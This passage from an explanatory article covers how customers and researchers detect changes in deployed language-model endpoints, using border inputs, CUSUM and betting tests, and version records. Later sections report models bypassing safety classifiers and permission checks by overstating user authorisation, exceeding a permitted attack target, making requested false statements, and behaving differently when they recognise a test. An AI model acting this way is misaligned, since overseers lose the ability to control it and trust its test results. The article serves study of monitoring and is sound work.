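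On an extended TinyChange with nine models, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks, again at GPT-4.1's prices. At that cost, Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61, even after the researchers improved it by lowering the temperature to zero. Reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year. Border inputs also detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

### Three draws and five prompts

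With only three replies per prompt, an unchanged model will often look as if it had changed. If two tokens are exactly tied, the chance that all three replies have the same token is 2 × (½)³ = 25%. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A rule that raised an alarm whenever any prompt stopped giving both tokens would therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful.

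If the draws are independent, the chance that it happens for all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A daily check with this stricter rule would raise a false alarm about once every three years, and an hourly check about nine times a year.

These figures also hold only if the ties are exact. If one token appears 80% of the time and the other 20%, the chance of three identical replies is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52%, and the chance that this happens for all five prompts is 3.8%, almost 40 times as high as with exact ties. The search for border inputs will pick up some of these uneven prompts, because it accepts any prompt that gives two different tokens in three tries.

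Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing frequencies. They measure the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new frequency. When two tokens are exactly tied, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5. For the uneven prompt, three replies with its usual token give only 0.2. They average the distance over the five prompts, so one or two unlucky prompts have a limited effect.

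When they monitored real endpoints, they also required a change to last. With one check a day, the average distance had to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. If the ties were exact and the draws independent, an unchanged endpoint would have about one chance in a trillion of reaching 0.5 on four given days in a row. The true risk must be higher, because replies collected within a short time may not be independent. For example, heavy load on a server could make the same token more likely in all three replies.

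### Changes that companies confirmed

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days in early 2026 and found eight changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, although the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds. Hourly monitoring at these endpoints' prices would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

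One of the eight changes matched an entry in Together AI's changelog. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size. The changelog also recorded a switch from one DeepSeek model to another on 23 January. The researchers had detected changes to the same DeepSeek model at two other companies, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, which may have made a similar switch. The other five changes remain unexplained.

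After a change, the tester may have to search for border inputs again, because they are specific to each model. If a prompt is a border input for one model, the odds that it is one for a different model are only 1.07 times those for any other prompt. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this search by always using the same ordinary prompts. Their system, Stability Monitor, collects 800 replies of a few tokens each and uses an embedding model to convert each reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. It then uses a permutation test to check whether old and new replies are further apart than replies from the same period.

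In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected a new model, a new version, new serving software and quantization at the first check after each change. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, it needed 18 checks to detect the change. The system adds up evidence over successive checks, which helps it detect small changes like this one.

Leshin and colleagues also monitored Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on several companies' services in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable. At DeepInfra, nearly every check reported a change, which may mean that the service was always variable rather than repeatedly altered. In December, the system reported a change at Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to a different hardware provider. This is one of the few cases in which a company has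 confirmed a change that an outside test detected, and the change apparently did not involve the model's weights.

### Which endpoints a customer can test

The cheapest tests depend on features that many endpoints lack.

| Test | What the tester needs | Replies per check |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities from before the change | About 10 |
| Border inputs | Prompts with tied answers and a temperature at or near zero | 15 |
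| Rank test | A trusted copy of the model | 100 |
| Model Equality Testing | Earlier answers or a trusted copy | About 250 |
| Stability Monitor | Earlier answers | 800 |
| Word counts and similar features | Earlier answers | 3,000 to 22,000 |

Few endpoints return log probabilities, and companies can change the terms of access while monitoring is under way. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. At the prices above, this would raise the yearly cost of log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70.

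Border inputs work on more endpoints. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched 131 endpoints and found at least one border input at 73% with 1,000 prompts. With 2,000 prompts and some extra effort for reasoning models, they found one at 78%. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its first token is part of the reasoning. Two endpoints at Amazon hid that text, so the researchers could not test them. The method would also fail on other models that always reason and hide the text.

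The study also left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which excluded many of the most capable models. The success rate for those models could be quite different.

People who use a model through a chat window usually can't see log probabilities or set the temperature. They can still save answers and compare them later, but they would need hundreds or thousands of replies to detect a change that a developer with the right endpoint can detect with ten or fifteen.

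## Why is gradual change harder to catch than sudden change?

A test that compares old answers with new ones depends on which old answers the tester uses. If a model changes overnight, the tester can use any answers from before that night. But if it changes a little every day, yesterday's answers are almost the same as today's, so comparing the two each day will find nothing, however long the change continues.

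### Comparing with yesterday or with day 0

Suppose a shop sends its chatbot the same mix of refund requests every day. On day 0 the chatbot refuses 2% of them, and the rate then climbs evenly to 5% on day 60, or 0.05 percentage points a day. To tell two days apart, the shop needs this many answers from each:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates on the two days. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same rule to state the smallest change a test can reliably detect.

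| Day 0 compared with | Difference in points | Answers needed from each day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.05 | 1.24 million |
| Day 7 | 0.35 | 27,200 |
| Day 30 | 1.5 | 1,860 |
| Day 60 | 3 | 585 |

With 585 answers a day, a test of each day against the day before would report a change about 5% of the time, no more often than if the chatbot had not changed at all. The same number of answers is enough to compare day 60 with day 0, if the shop kept the answers from day 0.

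The formula assumes that the answers are independent. In Kaplan's experiments, answers to different wordings of one question tended to agree, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With three times the variance, the shop would need about 1,750 answers instead of 585.

Averaging over longer periods helps, unless both periods keep moving forward. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation services, has separate checks for sudden and gradual decline. The gradual check compares the average score over the last 7 days with the average over the last 30, and gives a warning if the gap reaches one point. During a steady decline, those averages match the scores from about 3.5 and 15 days ago, so the gap between them never exceeds 11.5 days' worth of decline. A score that fell by 0.08 points a day would lose almost five points in 60 days without ever triggering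 this warning. For the shop's chatbot, the gap in refusal rates would stop growing at 0.58 points.

The survey of 189 endpoints by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also used a moving baseline, so its 37 suspected changes were jumps from one day to the next. The survey does not measure how much those endpoints drifted.

### The price of a fixed reference

Harmless changes also add to the difference from day 0. If the shop rewrites its returns policy and the provider improves the model's grammar, a sensitive test will report a change every day, and the staff will stop reading the reports.

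In *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated this problem with five agents that learned by asking each other questions. Some of the correct answers changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A chart with limits set from an early period kept raising alarms as they learned, while a chart that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps raised few.

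The researchers then had one agent give a stock phrase instead of real answers, eventually 75% of the time. When the agent switched over 10 steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row. When it switched over 800 steps, the chart moved its limits with the readings, which stayed largely within them. The other agents' accuracy fell more slowly than after the sudden switch but ended lower. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

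*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, a test that tolerates drift at one speed will miss faults that grow at up to twice that speed, however large they become. Suppose a test of a model's refusal rate has to ignore harmless drift of up to 0.05 points a day in either direction. If an improvement lowers the rate by 0.05 points a day while a fault raises it by 0.10, the measured rate rises by 0.05 points a day, as it could from harmless drift alone. No test of this rate can tell the two situations apart, even after the fault has added several points. Someone who knows that harmless drift nearly always goes one way may do better.

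Atarmla also simulated a monitor that adjusts its threshold to keep its alarm rate at 10%. A sudden jump of four standard deviations raised the rate to 26% before the monitor adapted, while a slow rise of eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

Regulators of medical software have the same problem when a company repeatedly updates an approved product. Suppose they accept any update that improves on the current version in one respect and is at most one percentage point worse in any other. Ten updates in a row could each give slightly fewer false positives but lower the detection rate for a disease by 0.9 points, so that the rate falls by nine points in total. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, and found that it occurred regularly in their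 simulations of simple approval rules.

Comparing every update with the original version would limit the total loss, but an update could still undo earlier improvements. The regulator therefore needs to compare each update with both the original and the previous version, as does a provider monitoring features across a series of updates.

### Looking too often

At a 5% false alarm rate, hourly tests would produce 438 false alarms a year. Even with one test a day, a false alarm is more likely than not within two weeks.

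The shop could divide its 5% chance of a false alarm among the 8,760 hourly tests in a year. The chance of any false alarm that year would then be at most 5%, but the 2.8 in the formula would rise to about 5.4. The shop would need about 2,160 answers from each period, instead of 585, to tell 2% from 5%. It would also have to decide in advance when to stop testing.

Many teams repeat an ordinary test on the most recent data. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied this practice in systems where one AI model, the judge, scores another's answers. Each time a new score arrived, Li repeated a standard test on the gap between the judge's scores and human scores. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing changed. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, the alarm came before the change.

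### Adding up small excesses

The statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds up small excesses over a fixed target until they are too large to blame on chance:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of refusals on day t, μ₀ is the number expected, and k is an allowance for changes too small to matter. The total starts at zero, can't fall below it, and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold, h. Suppose the shop sends 100 requests a day, expects two refusals, and sets k at 1 and h at 6.

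| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

No day reaches the five refusals that the shop earlier treated as a sign of change, but the total triggers an alarm on day 8. If the true rate stayed at 2%, this chart would raise a false alarm about once every 460 days on average, compared with about once every 20 days for the single-day rule.

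The CUSUM chart depends on knowing what normal variation looks like. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied agents that monitor themselves by predicting what they will observe, and found that CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift because the size of the prediction errors was not stable. Limiting false alarms can make such a chart miss real changes. Li calibrated the Page–Hinkley test, which is closely related to CUSUM, to keep false alarms within a limit, and it then detected a real switch to a more lenient judge only 8% of the time.

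### Betting that nothing has changed

Betting tests let the tester check the results at any time without raising the risk of a false alarm. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each answer at odds that would be fair if the model had not changed.

Suppose the shop knows that the old refusal rate was 2% and bets that it is now 5%. Each refusal multiplies its money by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.98 = 0.969. If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

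0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1,

so the shop cannot expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that its money ever reaches 1/α to at most α. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop therefore raises an alarm when its money reaches 20. It can check after every answer for as long as it likes.

If the rate has risen to 5%, the money usually reaches 20 after roughly 200 answers. That is far fewer than 585, partly because the shop knew the old rate exactly and guessed the new one correctly.

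Long quiet periods are a problem because losing bets use up the money. After 1,000 answers at the old rate, the shop would typically have about 0.000005 units left. If the rate then rose to 5%, the shop would need about 750 answers just to get back to one unit.

CUSUM solves this by starting again. In the form given by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, the rule is

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

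where Lₙ is the latest multiplier. Whenever the money falls below one unit, the tester tops it up before the next bet. The top-ups mean that a false alarm will eventually happen, but the average time before one is at least 1/α observations. With one bet an hour and a threshold of 8,760, that is at least a year. Shin and colleagues extend this to cases where nobody knows the exact distribution before or after the change, which is the usual situation with a language model.

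*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) handles the unknown date differently, by spreading the initial stake over every possible starting time. The test needs no separate reference batch because it ranks each new observation among all the earlier ones. But observations from after the change gradually become part of the comparison, so the evidence fades, and a change that isn't detected soon enough may never be.

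### Betting on language models

The auditing test by Richter and colleagues, which scores answers for a property such as toxicity, is a betting test. It sends each prompt to an old and a new version of a model. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier answers which scores are more typical of the old version. The bet on the next pair of scores, b and b′, multiplies the tester's money by

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

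The tolerance, ε, makes every bet slightly worse than fair. The tester makes money in the long run only if the two distributions of scores differ by more than ε, measured by how well such networks can tell them apart. The alarm threshold is still 1/α.

The researchers first set ε to zero and used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three models, saving ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. They needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

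They then set tolerances above zero. For toxicity, the strictest was 0.0038, the distance they measured when they changed only Llama 3's sampling settings, such as temperature. Five versions they had trained on unrelated tasks all exceeded this tolerance, and the test detected all five every time with 4,000 prompts. One of the five had become more toxic than a model someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less. For translation, they set the tolerance at 0.0072, the effect of adding examples to the prompt. The test detected a much better translation model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

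A tolerance could make slow drift harder to catch. With ε at 0.0038, 2,000 prompts without any change would shrink the tester's money to about 0.0005 units. A gradual change would stay within the tolerance for its early weeks, and the tester would have to win back those losses later. Shin and colleagues' top-ups should help, but Richter and colleagues tested only finished versions of models, not one that was still changing.

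Later betting tests for language models mostly check whether a provider secretly sends some requests to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests for this by asking the model to make random choices, because each model's choices are skewed in its own way. When 30% of requests went to a smaller model of the same family, the test needed 28 queries on average to detect it. It almost never detected a change in temperature alone within 200 queries.

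*SLICE* (2026) uses two of the same prompts to estimate what share of requests the provider has diverted. In *Betting against the simulator* (2026), this method failed when the provider made the advertised model's common replies even more common instead of substituting the expected model. Tests that learned what to bet on during the audit detected this change in every run, after 78 to 130 queries. These audits compare the endpoint with a local copy of the advertised model, an ideal reference because it cannot drift.

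Li used a test based on betting to handle a reference that can itself change. If a product's scores fall, either the product or the judge that scores it may have changed. Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. A change in the product cannot affect those scores, so a shift in them must come from the judge. When Li switched the judge to a newer version, the test correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

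### No benchmark for slow drift

No published benchmark appears to make repeated small changes to a language model and measure how soon different tests detect a change. TinyChange compares a model with separately altered copies rather than with a series of updates, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues likewise define the problem as a comparison of two points in time. Helm and colleagues simulated a slow change, but they did so by scripting how often one agent misbehaved, not by altering a model. Farran tested gradual drift on artificial data with a small prediction model.

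Kaplan's experiments are perhaps the closest evidence on this question. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from 0% to 100%. Kaplan then tested each version with questions about whether it would seek more resources or power than it needed. The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers fell compared with training on correct advice alone.

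| Harmful share of training data | Fall with reasoning off, in points | Fall with reasoning on, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 1 |
| 75% | 30 | 1 |
| 90% | 36 | 9 |
| 100% | 43 | 12 |

With reasoning on, none of the falls up to 75% was statistically significant. A monitor that tested only with reasoning on could therefore report a sudden change late in a steady process. But Kaplan trained each version separately from the same starting point. Real updates build on each other, so the experiment does not show how a sequence of updates would behave.

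### How much change is too little to matter?

Richter and colleagues set their tolerances by measuring how much harmless variation, such as different sampling settings, moves the scores. This prevents alarms about trivial differences, but it does not show that a larger difference is harmful or that a smaller one is safe. If the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, a rise of three percentage points in the refusal rate means 300 more refusals. The shop might accept that, but not a rise of 0.1 points in how often the chatbot reveals a customer's address.

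A monitor also has to apply its tolerance to the right groups. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same cost.

A provider knows best how much its model normally varies, but it benefits from a loose tolerance and cannot know what a three-point rise means to each customer. The customer is better placed to choose a tolerance for its own product. For products that need official approval, the choice belongs to the regulator. Under a 2019 proposal from the US Food and Drug Administration, a company would list the modifications it expected to make and its procedure for checking them, and the agency would approve both in advance. Feng and colleagues, who studied the proposal, point out that companies would benefit from making the list as broad as possible.

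Evaluators should set the tolerance before seeing the results. Kaplan used five points as a guide to what counts as no effect, but acknowledges not formally fixing this before taking the measurements. Kaplan also reports how large a change each negative result could have missed, so readers can apply a stricter tolerance.

Someone must also decide when to replace the reference. Xie (2026), in *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, suggests that an alarm might lead to human review, recalibration or suspending a feature. If the shop reviews a rise in refusals and decides that it is justified, the new answers can become the reference. If software replaces the reference automatically every month, the shop is again using a moving baseline, and a rise of 1.5 points a month may never exceed its tolerance.

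## What can outputs not settle?

A customer who knows that an endpoint has changed still has to find out what changed, why, and whether it matters. Collecting more outputs makes the customer more certain that the endpoint changed, but may not help answer any of these questions.

The log probabilities that follow the letter "x", for example, can change because of a new graphics chip as well as new training. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, who designed the test that tracks these probabilities, do not try to tell the two causes apart. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change in outputs, whatever the cause, because it can break an application or spoil an experiment. They see the test as a cheap way to detect when further investigation is needed.

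### Sensitive tests and specific tests

A test's sensitivity is the share of real changes it catches. Its specificity is the share of cases without a real change in which it raises no alarm. Both depend on what counts as a real change. A new chip counts for a researcher who needs identical conditions, but only a change in how the chatbot treats customers counts for the shop with the refund chatbot.

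If the company behind the chatbot makes 20 changes a year and two of them affect refunds, a test that detects all 20 catches both changes that matter to the shop but also raises 18 alarms about changes that don't. A higher threshold would not necessarily remove those 18 and keep the other two, because replacing the whole model may shift the log probabilities a lot without changing refund decisions, while light fine-tuning on refund conversations may change those decisions and barely shift the log probabilities.

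A quality benchmark has the opposite fault. It records only whether each answer is right, so it misses many changes that matter along with most harmless ones. When the score does change, the cause may have little to do with the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, as a well-known early study of ChatGPT showed.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the early summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. The paper compared the dated versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March and June, using 500 questions such as whether 17077 is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step and replied only "No".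 GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers tested were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every one composite. Even when the March version listed the divisors it had to check, it usually didn't check them.

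The table shows what would happen if the March version answered "prime" 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4% of the time, whichever number each was asked about.

| Version | Score on primes | Score on composites | Score on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| June | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

Both versions do no better than chance on the equal mix. A balanced test would therefore have correctly found no loss of ability, but it would have missed that the answer to nearly every question had flipped. The badly chosen questions were poor for testing mathematics but happened to be excellent for detecting change.

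Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour with a particular prompt. Fine-tuning can suppress a capability without removing it. A run of wrong answers therefore shows that those prompts no longer bring out the capability, but a different prompt might.

How much a change matters depends on the customer, as another result from the same study shows. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The researchers did not test whether the code between the marks was correct. Someone reading the answer in a chat window would hardly mind the marks, but software that ran each answer automatically would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor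 saw no evidence of lost capability, but they agreed that such changes make it hard to build reliable products.

Safeguards caused a similar confusion in 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranking second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The higher score is a better measure of what the model knows, but a student using it would get results closer to the lower one.

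On another benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, and the older Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards handed over to it. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that Opus did about 15% of the tasks. That share can't be calculated from the combined score alone.

### Different causes, identical answers

Comparing old and new answers can produce a good description of what changed, but finding the cause is harder. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 100 sensitive questions, and it answered 21% of them directly in March but only 5% in June. Its refusals shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a one-line apology. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but retraining or a new system prompt could have had the same effect. *ChatLog* (2023), a project that put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT at regular intervals,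 mentions budgets, engineering constraints and legal pressure as possible reasons for updates, but explicitly doesn't address why they happen.

Some causes are impossible to separate however many answers a tester collects. The softmax formula divides every token's score by the temperature. A provider that doubles the temperature therefore gets exactly the same probabilities as one that halves the weights the model uses to score tokens in its last step. Bayes' rule shows why more data would not help:

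odds of A over B, after the answers = odds before × P(answers | A) / P(answers | B)

If causes A and B give every possible answer the same probability, observing answers never changes the odds of A against B. In this case, log probabilities would distinguish the two causes if the provider calculates them before applying the temperature.

Other causes leave a trace in the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a trained classifier could tell which model had written a text about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. But when Cai, Shi and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized copies, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. The test by Gao and colleagues can often detect quantization because it compares whole batches of answers,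 but its score does not identify quantization as the cause.

Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the possible causes of a change by varying one layer of the system at a time. During the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, developers who called the models directly saw no decline, so comparing Claude Code with direct calls would have suggested that the problem was in the product rather than the weights. The shop can likewise send its test requests with and without its own system prompt, but it cannot vary the provider's router or serving software.

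### Changes that affect few requests

A test can also miss a change simply because none of its prompts triggers it. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of requests, the chance that n randomly chosen requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred answers without a single problem are still compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%.

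The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 affects an estimated 0.03% of traffic, so a tester would need to send about 10,000 different ordinary requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Sending the same 100 requests 100 times each would not be enough, because there is only a 3% chance that any of the 100 triggers the safeguard.

The chance of detecting a change also depends on who sends the requests. According to the system card passage quoted by Willison (2026), most of the affected traffic came from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguard would have affected up to 30% of their requests and almost none from anyone else. The shop could have tested its refund questions for years without encountering the safeguard.

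A tester who receives an altered answer may also not recognise it. Suppose that 80% of normal answers are good but only 60% of weakened ones are. A weakened model is then twice as likely as a normal one to give a poor answer, so seeing a poor answer raises the probability that the safeguard was active from 0.03% to just 0.06%. To find the effect, a tester would have to compare many answers from before and after the safeguard began. The table applies the earlier formula for comparing two rates to this case.

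| Share of test prompts that trigger the safeguard | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one trigger | Answers needed from each period to detect the fall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 700 million |
| 10% | 29 | 6,500 |
| 50% | 5 | 290 |
| 100% | 1 | 80 |

Every row has the same safeguard and differs only in the choice of prompts. A tester who suspects that a provider is holding back help with chip design can ask only about that, and may then need hundreds of answers instead of hundreds of millions.

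But the tester has to suspect the right thing, and in this case people learned what to suspect from Anthropic's own system card. The comparison also requires answers from before the change. Fable 5 had the safeguard from its first day, so no earlier answers from the same model existed. A tester with a different account could miss a safeguard that reacts to the customer's account as well as to the subject. A clean result clears the provider only of the suspicion tested and leaves open what happens on subjects the tester never thought of.

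A provider can search real traffic instead. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases from the company's internal use in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. An outsider would need a random sample of at least 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including one.

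All this assumes nobody is trying to defeat the tester. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could handle requests differently if they look like tests. Cryptographic theory also shows that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in a model that no feasible set of queries would reveal.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if the provider is honest, the model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and recent models show a lot of it.

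For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that readings of the model's internals linked the awareness to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

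The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The two figures come from different tests, so their closeness means little.

The effect of test awareness on behaviour seems to vary between models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 is more worrying because it misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed some of its awareness. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo, which had also tested Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

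A rise in test awareness between two versions can look like an improvement in behaviour. A model might misbehave in 10% of difficult situations in real use but never when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises 32% of tests and the new one 43%, as in the figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2, measured misbehaviour falls from 6.8% to 5.7% although nothing has changed for users. If real misbehaviour also rose to 12%, the test would give 6.8% for both versions and miss the decline in behaviour. This is an extreme case, since a model may still misbehave after recognising a test, and Anthropic's score does not show that awareness made the choices better.

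The rule of three also gives a weaker bound when a model can tell it is being tested. If the model hides a fault in 43% of 1,000 tests, only the other 570 provide evidence about real use, and a result with no faults is compatible with a fault rate of up to 0.53% instead of 0.3%. If the model recognises every test, the result provides no evidence about real use.

OpenAI reported that in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that the two models behave differently in that test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of this work. It said that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider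 that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

This problem matters much less for tests that only look for a change. A model might well recognise the single letter "x" as a test, but new weights would still shift the log probabilities of the tokens that follow it.

### Asking the model

If a user asks a model whether it has changed, its answer is based only on its current weights and the text in its input. The model has no access to its earlier weights, and it has no record of its earlier answers unless someone includes one in the input. Its training data also ends before its release. Anthropic gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it published their system card on 1 September. Unless these models can search the web, they have no access to what users have since reported about them.

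A model's answers about itself reveal little about even its current state. Cai and colleagues asked four open models and their quantized copies questions such as "Who are you?", 500 times each. The answers gave at most the model's family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Answers about size or quantization were right less than 5% of the time, and were often refusals or made-up numbers. When a system prompt identified a model as Llama, from Meta, its answers usually followed the prompt instead of its training, although a few contradicted the prompt.

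Training can also shape what a model reports about itself. In interviews with Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 often noted that its positive answers might only be a result of training. Anthropic also found that when a system prompt asked for a false statement, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to make it if it judged the harm to be low. An operator could therefore try to hide a change by telling the model to deny it. A confession is no better evidence than a denial, because an angry user can usually get one whether or not the model changed. The add-on by Goel and colleagues did get models to describe their own fine-tuning, but attaching it requires the weights.

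The answers are still worth saving. If the shop asks "Which model are you?" 100 times a month and the usual reply changes from one name to another, the system's behaviour has changed, even if neither name is correct.

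## What do version records add, and what do they leave out?

A model has no access to its own past, but the company that runs it can keep a record of changes to it. Most large providers publish part of this record as version names, release notes and sometimes system prompts. These can reveal a change that no outside test would have caught. How far a customer can rely on them depends on what the provider has promised and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

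### What a fixed version keeps fixed

A snapshot is a version of a model that the provider says will stay the same. An alias is a name that points to one snapshot now and may point to another later. The name alone doesn't always show which of the two a customer is using. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, while the similarly named claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model.

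Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of a snapshot, but it makes no such promise about the software around the model, including the router, the safety classifiers that screen requests and the code that picks each token. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences, and says they are the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly.

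Faults in this surrounding software caused the complaints about Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic could therefore have met the literal terms of its current promise while its router was sending up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In earlier documentation, Anthropic went further and stated that models with the same date were identical on all platforms "and do not change". The current, weaker promise describes the service more accurately.

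OpenAI says snapshots let a customer lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". This is a promise about results, and it leaves open which parts of the system stay fixed. For GPT-6 Astra, the only snapshot OpenAI lists is gpt-6-astra, which has no date in its name.

OpenAI's *Changelog* records a change made under a fixed model name. The company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in the service's image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A customer who had tested GPT-6 Sol on 23 September had results for a system that no longer existed, although the name was the same and the weights may have been too.

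| Provider | Promise for a fixed version | Example of a name that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration do not change | claude-sonnet-4-5 |
| OpenAI | Performance and behaviour remain consistent | chat-latest |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | gemini-flash-latest |

The last row comes from Google's documentation as it stood in July 2026. Google also promises an email two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, which gives customers time to save answers from the old model.

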